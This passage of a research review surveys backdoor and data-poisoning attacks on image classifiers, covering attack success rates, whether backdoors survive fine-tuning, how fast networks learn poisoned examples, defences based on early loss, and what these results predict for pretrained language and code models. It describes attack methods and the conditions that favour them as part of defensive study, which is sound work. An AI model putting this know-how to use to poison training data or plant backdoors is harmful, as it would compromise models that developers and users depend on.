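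To measure the effect, Xu and colleagues ran the same pipelines with at most ten poisoned images, too few to plant a backdoor. Correcting the schedule for one of the three attacks, WaNet, raised clean accuracy from 91.5% to 94.2%. Putting the faulty schedule into the BadNets pipeline lowered clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.1%. The schedule therefore caused a gap of more than two points that had looked like a side effect of certain backdoors. It also made defences look better than they were, because any further training on clean data improved the undertrained models and seemed to remove the backdoor without reducing clean accuracy. Xu and colleagues read 48 papers on defences in full and found two in which a claim of this kind rested decisively on the affected models.

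Heavy poisoning does reduce accuracy, though. With the correct schedule and a poison rate of 10%, BadNets models were about 2.1 points less accurate than the nearly unpoisoned ones across eleven runs. Li and colleagues measured an average loss more than twice as large at the same rate, but with different networks and a wider set of attacks.

### Which results hold up

The most recent check is *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026), which re-ran ten attacks on ResNet classifiers trained on four datasets with one protocol. The table gives attack success rates for four of the attacks. Blend is the overlay attack from *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, and Narcissus and Grond are newer clean-label attacks.

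| Attack | Poison rate | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BadNets | 0.3% | 100% | 99.8% | 94.0% | 86.7% |
| Blend | 5% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| Blend | 0.3% | 94.8% | 88.6% | 84.2% | 73.5% |
| Narcissus | 0.3% | 98.9% | 33.1% | 99.0% | 13.6% |
| Grond | 0.3% | 76.6% | 43.5% | 74.3% | 1.8% |

Among attacks that only alter data, the two from 2017 are the most reliable. At a 5% poison rate they work almost perfectly in every setting, and BadNets lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.2 points. Many of the subtler attacks are much less reliable. One designed to make poisoned images look ordinary inside the network succeeded on 20% to 67% of triggered images at a 5% poison rate. At a 0.3% rate, it succeeded on fewer than 3% on three of the four datasets. Two attacks that give the attacker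 more control, over training or over the finished model, succeeded on at least 99.5% of triggered images in every setting.

Tajalli and colleagues also tried a small vision transformer, which applies the architecture of language models to patches of an image. WaNet, which slightly warps the picture, and BppAttack, which reduces its range of colours, were substantially less successful on it.

### The limits of small datasets

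Training on CIFAR-10 takes little compute, so researchers can train the same network with and without poison and attribute the difference to the poison. They can also do this many times, as with the 90 models that classify digits. This evidence leaves no serious doubt that a few hundred altered images, and sometimes fewer than a hundred, can plant a backdoor in a classifier trained from scratch.

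Poisoning percentages from small datasets are a poor guide to how much poison a larger system would need. Tajalli and colleagues found that, at a 0.3% poison rate, the success of BadNets falls from 100% on CIFAR-10 to 86.7% on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with larger pictures. Imagenette has only about 9,500 training images, so 0.3% is about 28 poisoned images, compared with 150 for CIFAR-10. This lower count, rather than the larger pictures, might explain the whole difference. But the count can't be all that matters, because BadNets also does worse on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, even though Tiny ImageNet gets 300 poisoned images at the same rate. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes and a harder task, and the experiment does not separate these factors.

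Poison counts do not transfer directly to language models either. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* trained its model for 100 passes over CIFAR-10, so the model trained on each of the 75 poisoned images about 100 times, far more often than a language model usually trains on a pretraining document.

Small datasets can also make defences look better than they are. Wu and colleagues found that most defences scored much lower on Tiny ImageNet than on the three datasets with fewer classes, and recommended testing on larger datasets. Even Tiny ImageNet has only 100,000 training images, each 64 by 64 pixels.

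*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) describes an attempt to run standard attacks on the complete ImageNet dataset, starting from a pretrained network and training for about one more epoch. Most of the attacks had never been tried on a dataset that large, and the experimenters had to modify them until they worked significantly better than chance. They could not run BppAttack because its official code ran out of memory.

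## Experiments on fine-tuned image classifiers

An attacker can target a developer who fine-tunes a downloaded network in two ways. The network may already contain a backdoor, in which case the attack works only if the backdoor survives fine-tuning on clean data. Or the network may be clean but the fine-tuning data poisoned. We can infer little about one case from results for the other, but the outcome in both depends on how much of the network the fine-tuning changes.

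A classifier has a feature extractor, $\varphi$, which turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers called features, and a last layer with weights $w$, which turns the features into class scores, $w \cdot \varphi(x)$. Some developers freeze all or most of the extractor, keeping those parameters fixed, and train only the last layer or the last few. Others continue training every layer, which is called end-to-end fine-tuning.

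### From US to Swedish traffic signs

Gu and colleagues took their backdoored detector of US traffic signs and adapted it to recognise Swedish ones, as a victim might. They froze the convolutional layers, which extract the features, and trained the three fully connected layers after them from scratch on clean Swedish signs. This was a popular way to reuse a network at the time. For comparison, they did the same with a US network that had no backdoor.

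| Starting point | Accuracy on clean Swedish signs | Accuracy on signs with the sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Honest US network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored US network | 74.9% | 61.6% |

The sticker lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points for the network without a backdoor and by 13.3 points for the backdoored one. The backdoored network was more accurate on clean signs, so a buyer who compared the two on those signs would have picked it. The backdoor was much weaker than it had been on US signs, where the network trained to give stickered signs any wrong label classified only 1.3% of them correctly.

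The neurons that respond only to the sticker are in the last convolutional layer. The victim copied that layer and the ones before it unchanged, so the neurons also fired on Swedish signs with stickers. The new layers reacted too, which is more informative because their training data contained no stickers. The arithmetic of the three-pixel classifier suggests an explanation. These neurons are inactive on clean signs, so training leaves the weights that lead out of them near their random starting values. When a sticker activates the neurons, the random weights add arbitrary amounts to the class scores. That would lower accuracy but would not let the attacker choose which wrong label comes out.

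Gu and colleagues also tried stronger versions of the attack that worked through the same neurons. One version lowered accuracy to 45.1% on stickered signs and 68.3% on clean signs. The 25% drop reported in the paper's abstract matches this version rather than the original attack.

### Retraining every layer

Freezing the convolutional layers protects any backdoor in them, so fine-tuning the whole network should be a harder test for a backdoor to survive. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) reproduced three published attacks, on face recognition, spoken digits and traffic signs, and then continued training each network on clean data. It also tested pruning, which deletes the neurons that are least active on clean inputs until accuracy on those inputs starts to fall. Fine-pruning combines the two methods by pruning the network first and then fine-tuning what is left. The table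 gives attack success rates.

| Backdoored network | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points. For traffic signs, any wrong label counted as a success for the attacker, so those figures are not quite comparable with the others.

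Liu and colleagues attribute the failures of plain fine-tuning to backdoor neurons being inactive on clean inputs. A neuron that outputs zero on every clean input receives no gradient, so clean training leaves it unchanged. This explanation is plausible for the traffic signs but doesn't fit the other results well. They use the face network to illustrate neurons that respond only to the trigger, yet fine-tuning removed that network's backdoor completely. They also built versions of the attacks in which clean and triggered inputs activate the same neurons. If inactivity on clean inputs protected backdoors, fine-tuning should work better against these versions. It did for traffic signs, where the attack's success rate fell from 89.9% to 41.9%, but for spoken digits it worked slightly worse than against the original attack.

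Backdoors may also be harder to remove when the attacker poisons fewer images. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) planted four backdoors in CIFAR-10 classifiers at poison rates from 0.5% to 20%. Fine-tuning on clean data worked well at rates of 10% and above but mostly failed at 5% and below. With BadNets at a rate of 1%, fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate only from 100% to 99.8%. Averaged over all four attacks at rates of 1% and 0.5%, the success rate fell from 89.9% to 74.4%, and retraining only the last layer did not lower it at all.

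Min and colleagues attribute the difference to the features. At a 10% poison rate, triggered images form their own cluster in feature space, and a small adjustment to the last layer can separate it from the target class. At 1%, triggered images lie among the clean images of the target class. To test this explanation, the researchers reset the last layer to random values, froze it, and retrained everything before it, which forces the features to change. The average attack success rate fell to 15.1%, and clean accuracy fell by 2.9 points. This result is better evidence than the cluster plots, which project a space with hundreds of dimensions onto two.

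This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, who argue that a backdoor survives fine-tuning because it is separate from the clean task, whereas Min and colleagues argue that it survives because the two are not separate. Both could be right, but in different networks. Triggered images can form a separate cluster and still use neurons that clean images activate, in which case clean training can change those neurons.

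The poison rate may also matter in fewer cases than it seems to. In the much larger benchmark by Dunnett and colleagues, with 122,236 runs, varying the rate among 1%, 5% and 10% made little difference to most of the 16 removal methods, although one of the two best methods got worse at low rates. The type of attack, the dataset and the amount of clean data all mattered more. Fine-tuning methods lost much more clean accuracy when the defender had only two or ten clean images per class instead of a hundred.

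Dunnett and colleagues also found that, after a defence is applied, the model often stops giving triggered images the attacker's label but gives them another wrong one. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can measure only clean accuracy, which can be a misleading guide to whether the defence worked. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) studies an attacker who changes the weights directly. A small convolutional network recovered nearly all its lost clean accuracy after one epoch of clean fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, yet the attack still succeeded more than 99% of the time after 20 epochs. In a ResNet-18, the same fine-tuning cut the attack's success rate from 93.5% to 40.3%.

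All these defenders fine-tune on the original task. Someone who downloads a general-purpose network usually trains it for a new task, and attackers have designed backdoors for this case. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes earlier backdoors that stay dormant until the victim fine-tunes the network. For some of them, the attacker assumes that the victim leaves the encoder layers frozen.

### Poison in the fine-tuning data

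In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) used a pretrained network that had not been tampered with and studied how little poisoned data it takes to make the fine-tuned network misclassify one particular image. This is not strictly a backdoor, because there is no trigger, but it clearly shows the effect of freezing the pretrained layers.

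"Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks" (2018) tested an attack on a classifier trained to tell dogs from fish. The classifier was a frozen network pretrained on ImageNet with a new last layer, which was trained on 900 images of each class plus one poisoned image. The poisoned image was correctly labeled and looked ordinary to a person. The attack aimed to make the classifier mislabel one target image, and it succeeded in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target. The median confidence in the wrong label was 99.6%, and accuracy on other images fell by 0.2 points on average. The attacker knew the pretrained network exactly but not the training data.

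The poisoned image works because the frozen network gives it almost the same features as the target. Call the poisoned image $p$ and the target $t$. For any last layer $w$ that training might produce,

$$|w \cdot \varphi(p) - w \cdot \varphi(t)| \le \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert \varphi(p) - \varphi(t) \rVert$$

If the poisoned image and the target have nearly the same features, they get nearly the same score, so a last layer that fits the poisoned image's label with some margin also gives the target that label. The target can avoid that label only if the last layer misclassifies the poisoned image, which was unnecessary here because the layer had 2,048 weights for 1,801 training images, enough to fit every one of them. Shafahi and colleagues say that a 100% success rate should not be expected in general.

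End-to-end fine-tuning gives the network another way to fit a poisoned image without misclassifying the target, by changing the feature extractor $\varphi$. When Shafahi and colleagues fine-tuned every layer of a small CIFAR-10 network, an attack with a single poisoned image failed. Training altered the early layers until the poisoned image had features typical of its own class, while the target's features stayed where they were. The boundary between the classes hardly moved, whereas it had rotated by 23 degrees on average when the extractor was frozen. Shifting the target's features along with those of the poisoned images took about 50 poisoned images, made by a more elaborate method, and even then the attack succeeded only about 60% of the time on one pair of classes.

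Comparing one poison image with fifty overstates the difference between the two experiments, which used different networks and datasets. The CIFAR-10 training set is about 28 times larger than the set of dogs and fish, so the poison rates are closer, at 0.06% for the dogs and fish and 0.1% for CIFAR-10.

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, used a similar method to plant an actual backdoor. Their poisoned images have correct labels and don't show the trigger, which first appears when the attacker uses it. They froze a pretrained network and trained a new last layer on two ImageNet classes, with 800 clean images of each and 100 poisoned ones. Over ten pairs of classes, accuracy was 98.2% on clean images and 43.7% on triggered ones. With two classes, every error is the attacker's chosen label, so the attack success rate was 56.3%. Mislabelled images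 with a visible trigger succeeded only slightly more often, at 57.6%. The attack was harder with 1,000 classes, where 400 poisoned images gave a success rate of 36%.

Retraining more of the network weakened this backdoor as well. In a separate test, accuracy on triggered images rose from 50.4% when only the last layer was new to 64.6% when all three fully connected layers were. The convolutional layers stayed frozen both times, so the test did not cover end-to-end fine-tuning. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) reports that the attack does not work at all on networks trained from scratch.

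Frozen features help the attacker but are not required. Souri and colleagues built a hidden-trigger attack that works on networks trained from scratch, and *MetaPoison* (2020) had already done the same for attacks on a single image.

### How far success depends on the test

Researchers had tested each of these attacks under conditions they chose themselves. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues recreated the original set-ups and then changed one condition at a time. The table covers the single-image attack from *Poison Frogs!*, the hidden-trigger backdoor, and the clean-label backdoor from *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, which targets models trained from scratch. Each figure is the share of 100 trials that succeeded, with one test image each.

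| Condition | Single image | Hidden trigger | Clean label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original set-up | 92% | 69% | 86% |
| Standard augmentation and optimiser | 51% | 11% | 1% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim's network | 4% | 18% | 80% |
| ResNet-18 pretrained on different data | 16% | 25% | 2% |
| Attacker does not know the architecture | 4% | 2% | 86% |

Most of these changes make the test more realistic, and most of them severely weaken the attacks. Pretraining on different data matters because the original fine-tuning experiments reused the pretraining data, which few real victims would do. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that proper transfer learning may be less vulnerable, but their figures don't quite show that, because this test also switched the network to a ResNet-18. The single-image attack was more successful in this test than in the other ResNet-18 row.

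Their standardised benchmark better isolates the role of frozen features. In one setting, the victim freezes a pretrained extractor and trains a last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisoned. In the other, the victim trains from scratch on 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned, so the poison rate is 1% in both. The strongest single-image attack, Bullseye Polytope, succeeded 85% of the time against the frozen extractor and 2.3% of the time against training from scratch. But the 85% rate requires the attacker to have the victim's exact extractor. The same poisoned images succeeded only 8.5% of the time against frozen extractors with other architectures. On Tiny ImageNet, the gap between the known extractor and training from scratch was smaller, with success rates of 100% against the known extractor, 10.5% against unknown ones and 44% against training from scratch.

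Even 25 poisoned images may be more than an attacker could plant, since the fine-tuning set has only 250 images per class. When Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for the ten class names, no single source supplied more than 14 of the first 100 results.

They also varied the dataset size while holding the poison rate at 1%. As the training set grew from 500 to 50,000 images, the success rate of the single-image attack rose from 46% to 78%, while that of a related attack fell from 100% to 26%. The clean-label backdoor's success rate stayed at or below 10% up to 10,000 images and reached 92% at 50,000. A poison rate therefore doesn't predict success unless one also knows the dataset size and the attack.

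### What this predicts for large pretrained models

Freezing layers during fine-tuning helps an attacker in two ways. It preserves any backdoor already in those layers, and it lets someone who poisons the fine-tuning data know in advance which features the victim's network will compute. Attackers often have similar advantages with large pretrained models. The weights may be public, and because retraining all of them is expensive, many developers freeze them and train only an adapter, a small set of added weights. Backdoors in the original weights should therefore survive adapter training fairly well, and small amounts of poison in the fine-tuning data should be effective.

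An adapter, however, differs from a new last layer because it usually sits inside the network, so training it changes the features. Adapter training therefore falls somewhere between Shafahi and colleagues' two experiments. End-to-end fine-tuning may also barely change the features if it is short and gentle. The vision experiments predict more persistence where the features change less, but not how much more, so persistence needs to be measured separately in language models.

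Researchers still lack a reliable method for removing backdoors. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), which studies models that process both images and text, uses clean fine-tuning and fine-pruning as baselines. Liu and colleagues proposed fine-pruning eight years earlier. In the 2026 paper, the defender retrains only the adapter, on 1,000 clean examples.

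The fragility that Schwarzschild and colleagues found may carry over to language models less well than the effect of freezing. They tested only attacks whose poisoned images have to look innocent and carry correct labels, and such attacks depend on tiny pixel changes tuned to a particular network. Text doesn't allow such changes. But someone who contributes fine-tuning examples for a code model can often write both the prompt and the answer, so they can openly pair a trigger with the output they want. This attack is closer to BadNets, which needs no knowledge of the victim model's features.

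## Measurements of how image classifiers learn poisoned examples

The evidence so far comes from finished models. Researchers who plant the poison know which training images carry it, so they can track poisoned and clean images separately during training. After each epoch, they compute the average loss on each group. Comparing the two loss curves shows whether the network learns the backdoor before or after the ordinary task.

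A network could plausibly learn poisoned examples before or after clean ones. A frog with a patch and the label "truck" is mislabelled, and networks usually fit mislabelled pictures late, after they have learned what most frogs and trucks look like. But the patch predicts the label perfectly and is much easier to recognise than a truck. The order should therefore depend on how quickly the network learns to recognise the patch. This matters because some defences search for poison among the examples that a network learns first.

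### Fast learning at a 10% poison rate

Li and colleagues plotted the loss on poisoned and clean images during training for nine attacks on CIFAR-10. They trained a small network, WideResNet-16-1, with 5,000 poisoned images and no data augmentation. The loss on poisoned images fell much faster than the loss on clean images in all nine cases, and was almost zero after two epochs in six. The three slower attacks were SIG, a clean-label attack that overlays a wave pattern, and two attacks that target the network's internal features.

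In *DLP*, Ying and Wu (2023) found the same order for BadNets and SIG when they measured accuracy instead of loss. They used the same network, dataset and poison rate, so their result confirms the finding only under those conditions.

Li and colleagues add that networks learn stronger attacks faster. The three slower attacks had the lowest success rates of the nine, but two of them succeeded on more than 99% of triggered images, so comparing them with the other six is weak evidence that strength affects learning speed. Varying the poison rate of a single attack, BadNets, gives better evidence. The loss on poisoned examples fell faster at 5% than at 1%, and fastest at 10%.

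### A defence that relies on the gap

If poisoned images really have unusually low loss early in training, a defender should be able to find them that way. Li and colleagues built a two-stage defence on this idea. The first stage lasts 20 epochs and replaces the usual average loss with

$$J_1 = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\big[\operatorname{sign}(\mathcal{L}(x,y)-\gamma)\cdot\mathcal{L}(x,y)\big]$$

where $D$ is the whole training set, $\mathcal{L}(x,y)$ is the cross-entropy loss on one example and $\gamma$ is a threshold of 0.5. An image has a loss of 0.5 when the model gives its label a probability of about 0.61. Above the threshold the sign is positive and training lowers the loss as usual. Below it the sign is negative, so training pushes the loss back up. Clean images end up hovering around the threshold while poisoned images drop through it. Li and colleagues attribute this to the speed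 at which the poisoned loss falls, although the formula pushes back on both kinds of image alike.

The defender then sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss as suspects. Training continues normally on the full dataset for 60 epochs to recover clean accuracy. The last 20 epochs minimise

$$J_2 = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in \hat D_c}[\mathcal{L}(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in \hat D_b}[\mathcal{L}(x,y)]$$

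where $\hat D_b$ contains the suspects and $\hat D_c$ everything else. The minus sign makes training raise the loss on the suspects, so the model unlearns the link between the trigger and the target class.

The table shows the share of suspected images that were poisoned, for BadNets at a 10% poison rate. Picking images at random would give 10%.

| Dataset | Ordinary loss | Loss with threshold |
|---|---|---|
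| CIFAR-10 | 26% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 89% | 100% |
| ImageNet subset | 21% | 100% |

The first column shows that the gap is short-lived. After 20 epochs of ordinary training, many clean images also have very low loss, and ranking by loss does little better than chance on two of the three datasets. Choosing an earlier epoch doesn't solve the problem, because the curves are averages and some poisoned images still have high loss then. The threshold works by keeping the clean images' loss from falling as low as the poisoned images' loss.

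On CIFAR-10, the full defence lowered the average success rate of ten attacks from 97.7% to 7.7% without reducing clean accuracy. At a poison rate of 1%, it lowered the success rate of each of six attacks to 13.4% or less. Low early loss can therefore be used to help identify poisoned examples under these training conditions.

It is less reliable under other attacks. Wu and colleagues ran the defence in BackdoorBench against a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10. At a 10% poison rate, all 500 images it flagged were poisoned. At 5%, none were, although a random 500 would have included about 25. The poisoned images must therefore have been harder to learn than many clean ones. At the 10% rate, a clean-label attack puts the trigger on all 5,000 images of the target class. At 5%, the network also trains on 2,500 clean images with the same label, so the trigger is less useful for predicting the class.

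### Backdoors that networks learn slowly

Wu and colleagues also measured the loss curves of PreAct-ResNet18 under the BadNets, Blend and SIG attacks. In most runs, the loss on poisoned examples fell faster than the loss on clean ones, and the gap widened with a higher poison rate or a stronger trigger. In some BadNets runs, the loss on poisoned examples fell more slowly, but the finished models still had high attack success rates, so a network can evidently learn a backdoor thoroughly without learning it first.

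Wu and colleagues suggest data augmentation as the explanation, because random crops and flips can remove or move a small patch. They did not test this by switching augmentation off. Li and colleagues trained without augmentation to produce their BadNets curves, and the poisoned loss fell quickly. This fits the explanation, but the two experiments also used different networks.

In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) tracked seven attacks on CIFAR-10 separately for 50 epochs each, using 25 to 1,500 poisoned images. Every attack produced a loss curve unlike that of clean images, but the network learned some attacks faster than clean data and others more slowly. An attack that blends random noise into the picture was substantially harder to learn than clean images at a low poison rate and easier at a high one. Alex and colleagues say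 they turn augmentation off when tracking losses for their defence. If they also did so for these curves, augmentation can't be the only cause of slow learning.

Alex and colleagues then planted all seven backdoors in one dataset to test what this means for defenders. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 81.1% of the time on average. Removing the 15% of images with the lowest early loss and retraining lowered the average only to 63.9%. Their method, BaDLoss, compares each image's loss curve with those of 250 images known to be clean, and removes the 40% that differ most in either direction. It lowered the average to 8.0%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 91.8% to 88.4%. The comparison favours BaDLoss because it discards far more data and uses trusted images. The low-loss filter also lacked Li and colleagues' unlearning stage, which had been unstable in Alex and colleagues' tests. Even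 so, a filter that removes only the images learned fastest will miss poison that the network learns slowly.

Li, Xia and colleagues (2023) argue in *Dynamics-Aware Loss for Learning with Label Noise* that networks first learn the patterns most examples share and only eventually memorise the link between trigger and target class. They poisoned 100 images, 0.2% of the training set, and trained with augmentation. They measured only the final success rates and didn't track the poisoned images during training, so they inferred the timing from earlier research on mislabelled data.

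Those final rates give some indirect evidence about timing. Cross-entropy weights each example's gradient by $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the label. An image with $p = 0.01$ therefore gets a weight of 100, which forces the network to fit difficult and mislabelled examples. Generalised cross-entropy instead uses the weight $p^{q-1}$, which is about 4 for the same image when $q = 0.7$. The new loss of Li, Xia and colleagues raises $q$ steadily during training, up to 1.5, where that image's weight is 0.1. Once $q$ exceeds 1, the loss also adds a term that reinforces the model's own predictions.

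On CIFAR-100, a patch trigger succeeded 96.1% of the time with cross-entropy, 98.8% with generalised cross-entropy, and 0.4% with the new loss. In the settings listed for that dataset, the new loss starts at $q = 0.6$ and passes 0.7, the fixed value in the comparison, after about 17 of 150 epochs. Until then it puts more weight on hard examples than the fixed version does, so whatever blocked the backdoor happened later. Separate loss curves would have shown whether the network had not yet learned the backdoor by that point or had learned it and then lost it.

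### Why the gradients of poisoned images agree

Wu and colleagues looked for the cause of fast learning in the gradients, the derivatives that tell training how to change each parameter. For a single parameter $\theta_j$, let $g_j$ be the derivative of one example's loss. The gradient signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\text{GSNR}(\theta_j) = \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}[g_j]\big)^2}{\operatorname{Var}[g_j]}$$

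with the mean and variance taken over a group of examples. The ratio is high when most examples in the group push the parameter in the same direction by similar amounts. Suppose four poisoned images have derivatives of −0.9, −1.0, −1.1 and −1.0. Their mean is −1.0 and their variance 0.005, so the ratio is 200. Four clean images with derivatives of 1.0, −1.0, 0.8 and −0.6 have a mean of 0.05 and a variance of about 0.75, so the ratio is 0.003. The clean images pull just as hard individually but almost cancel out.

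The three-pixel classifier shows that such agreement comes from poisoned images sharing both a trigger and a target. Every poisoned cat has a lit third pixel and the label "dog", so all of them push the third weight up. Clean images have different labels, so cats push the first weight down and dogs push it up.

On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues found a much higher ratio for poisoned images than for clean ones at every poison rate and trigger strength, especially early in training. The average gradient size was also larger for poisoned images. Their claim that these measurements "perfectly explain" the learning speeds goes too far, because they measured the gradients only for Blend, and the slow cases that most need explaining were BadNets runs.

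In an earlier version of BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues note that the ratio for poisoned images falls as the poison rate or trigger strength increases, even though the network then learns these images faster. Gradients shrink as the loss approaches zero, but this wouldn't change the ratio if they all shrank by the same factor. Perhaps the easy poisoned images soon contribute almost nothing, and the remaining gradients come from a few difficult images whose gradients agree less. The ratio would then be partly a result of learning speed as well as a cause of it.

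Agreement alone is not enough for fast learning, because the poisoned images also have to make up enough of the training data. For a poison rate $r$, the gradient of the average loss is

$$\bar g = r\,\bar g_{\text{poisoned}} + (1-r)\,\bar g_{\text{clean}}$$

For poisoned and clean images to affect the model's updates equally, the average poisoned gradient has to be 9 times as large as the average clean gradient at a poison rate of $r = 10\%$, and 999 times as large at 0.1%. A batch of 128 images, a common size for one training step, contains about 13 poisoned images at 10%, while at 0.1% about seven batches out of eight contain none. Wu and colleagues also say that at 0.1%, the poisoned images have large gradients that agree with one another, but there are too few of these images to dominate the updates.

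The argument from a shared target also doesn't apply to every backdoor. Gu and colleagues trained one network to label each triggered digit as the next one up, so the poisoned images had ten different labels. They still shared a trigger, but their gradients should have been less aligned than if they had also shared a label. Poisoned code examples could fall anywhere between these two cases, depending on how much of the attacker's output stays the same across examples.

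The newest gradient measurements are meant to show which part of a network learns the backdoor. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a two-layer branch parallel to a WideResNet, connecting the input directly to the classifier, and averaged the two branches' predictions. For eight attacks, they compared the size of the gradient at each branch's output over the first six epochs.

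Before training, the ratio of the short branch's gradient to the main branch's was close to 1 for all images. It stayed near 1 for clean images but rose above 20 for images poisoned with BadNets and above 1,000 for those poisoned with SIG and another clean-label attack. The network therefore learned the backdoor mainly through the short branch at first. This supports the idea that a trigger is simpler to learn than an object, but it doesn't test whether the gradients of different poisoned images agree. Zhu and colleagues take that claim from earlier work.

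A ratio of 1,000 may reflect feedback during training more than the trigger itself. The loss depends on the average of the two branches' predictions, so the branch that already gives the poisoned label more probability receives more of the gradient until it is nearly certain. A small early lead can therefore grow by itself. The short branch also contains an attention mechanism designed to pick out triggers, so its advantage can't be due to simplicity alone. Zhu and colleagues add that the effect is temporary, because without further intervention the main branch eventually learns the backdoor too.

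### Whether poison rate and trigger strength reconcile the findings

The best evidence that poison rate and trigger strength affect learning speed comes from comparisons within a single study, where the network and training procedure stay the same. Li and colleagues found that networks learned BadNets faster as the poison rate rose. Wu and colleagues found the same for Blend and SIG as either the poison rate or the trigger strength rose. In Alex and colleagues' experiments, one attack was learned more slowly than clean data at a lower poison rate but faster than clean data at a higher one.

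Wu and colleagues' measurements of forgetting support the same conclusion. They counted a forgetting event whenever the model classified a training image according to its label in one epoch but not in the next. With the Blend attack, the model forgot poisoned images less often as the poison rate or the trigger strength increased. It forgot them less often than clean images only when both were high enough.

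This suggests that while the trigger is too rare or too faint for the network to pick up, a dirty-label poisoned image is just a mislabelled picture, which the network fits late. Once the network has picked up the trigger, the image would become one of the easiest in the dataset to fit. More poison or a stronger trigger would make the network pick it up sooner. This explanation would also fit the later onset that researchers have reported in code models, since language-model training often involves very low poison rates.

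Explaining the slow BadNets runs requires one more condition, that the trigger still reaches the network after augmentation. This could count as part of trigger strength, since a patch that cropping often removes is in effect a weaker trigger. The choice of network probably also matters. The small network that Li and colleagues used reached only 89.1% accuracy on clean data, compared with 93.7% for PreAct-ResNet18 in Wu and colleagues' tests. A weaker network takes longer to fit clean images, which would make it seem to learn the poisoned ones quickly by comparison.

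None of these studies separates poison rate from poison count. Nearly all their detailed measurements use CIFAR-10, where 1% of the training set is always 500 images. The rate should matter if learning speed depends on the balance between poisoned and clean gradients, while the count should matter if the network only has to be trained on the trigger enough times. These two possibilities lead to very different predictions for a language model trained on billions of tokens.

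The pattern may also depend on the training task. Alex and colleagues cite research in which clean and poisoned images behaved much more alike under contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels to recognise altered copies of the same image, than under supervised learning. Next-token prediction also needs no human labels, but it is closer to supervised learning because each token acts as a label.

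### When a poisoned example counts as memorised

Li, Xia and colleagues say that networks "memorise" the link between trigger and target, meaning roughly that they learn it late. A stricter definition asks whether the model could have got the label right without training on that example. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define the memorisation of example $i$ in a training set $S$ as

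$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr_{h \leftarrow S}[h(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{h \leftarrow S \setminus i}[h(x_i) = y_i]$$

The first term is the probability that a model $h$ trained on all of $S$ gives example $i$ its label, and the second is the same probability for a model trained without that example. Both are averages over the randomness of training. A score near 1 means the model gives that label only if it trained on that example. A score near 0 usually means the model can learn the label from the other examples. The label $y_i$ is the one recorded in the dataset, so for the frog labelled "truck", "truck" counts as the correct answer.

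Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 models on random 70% subsets of CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on subsets of ImageNet, because leaving out one example at a time would take millions of training runs on a dataset of 50,000. They estimated how strongly each example was memorised by comparing the models that had trained on it with those that had not. About 32% of ImageNet examples scored 0.3 or more. High-scoring examples were a mixture of unusual pictures, outliers and wrong labels. Memorisation played a much smaller role on MNIST, where the images of each digit are numerous and similar.

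Consider 500 CIFAR-10 images with the same patch and the false label "truck". Remove one of them, a frog, and train on the rest. To the resulting model, that frog is simply a new picture with the trigger, and the probability that the model calls it a truck is roughly the attack success rate with 499 poisoned images. If training fits every poisoned image, the first term in the formula is 1, so for dirty-label poison

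$$\text{mem}(i) \approx 1 - \text{ASR}(k-1)$$

where $\text{ASR}(k-1)$ is the attack success rate, as a fraction, with the other $k-1$ poisoned images. An attack that succeeds 98% of the time gives each poisoned image a score of only about 0.02. The more successful the backdoor, the less the model has memorised any single poisoned image, even though all 500 labels are wrong. In that sense the backdoor is a rule that the poisoned images teach jointly.

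This also applies to the 100 poisoned images of Li, Xia and colleagues. With ordinary cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, their patch trigger succeeded 99.9% of the time. Removing one of the images would hardly change that rate, so the average score should be around 0.001. A trigger spread over the whole picture succeeded 68.2% of the time, which implies an average score of about 0.3. By this definition, the network did not memorise the individual images with the patch, though it may well have learned the patch late, which is a separate property.

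The score rises when few other examples carry the same trigger. Telling what the model has learned in that case also requires Feldman and Zhang's influence score, which uses the same formula but checks the prediction on a different image. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the cases, and they use a new triggered image for this check.

| Other images with the trigger | Labelled "truck" without this example | Labelled "truck" with it | Memorisation | Influence on a new triggered image |
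|---|---|---|---|---|
| 499 | 98% | 100% | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 40% | 100% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| 0, no rule learned | 1% | 99% | 0.98 | 0.00 |
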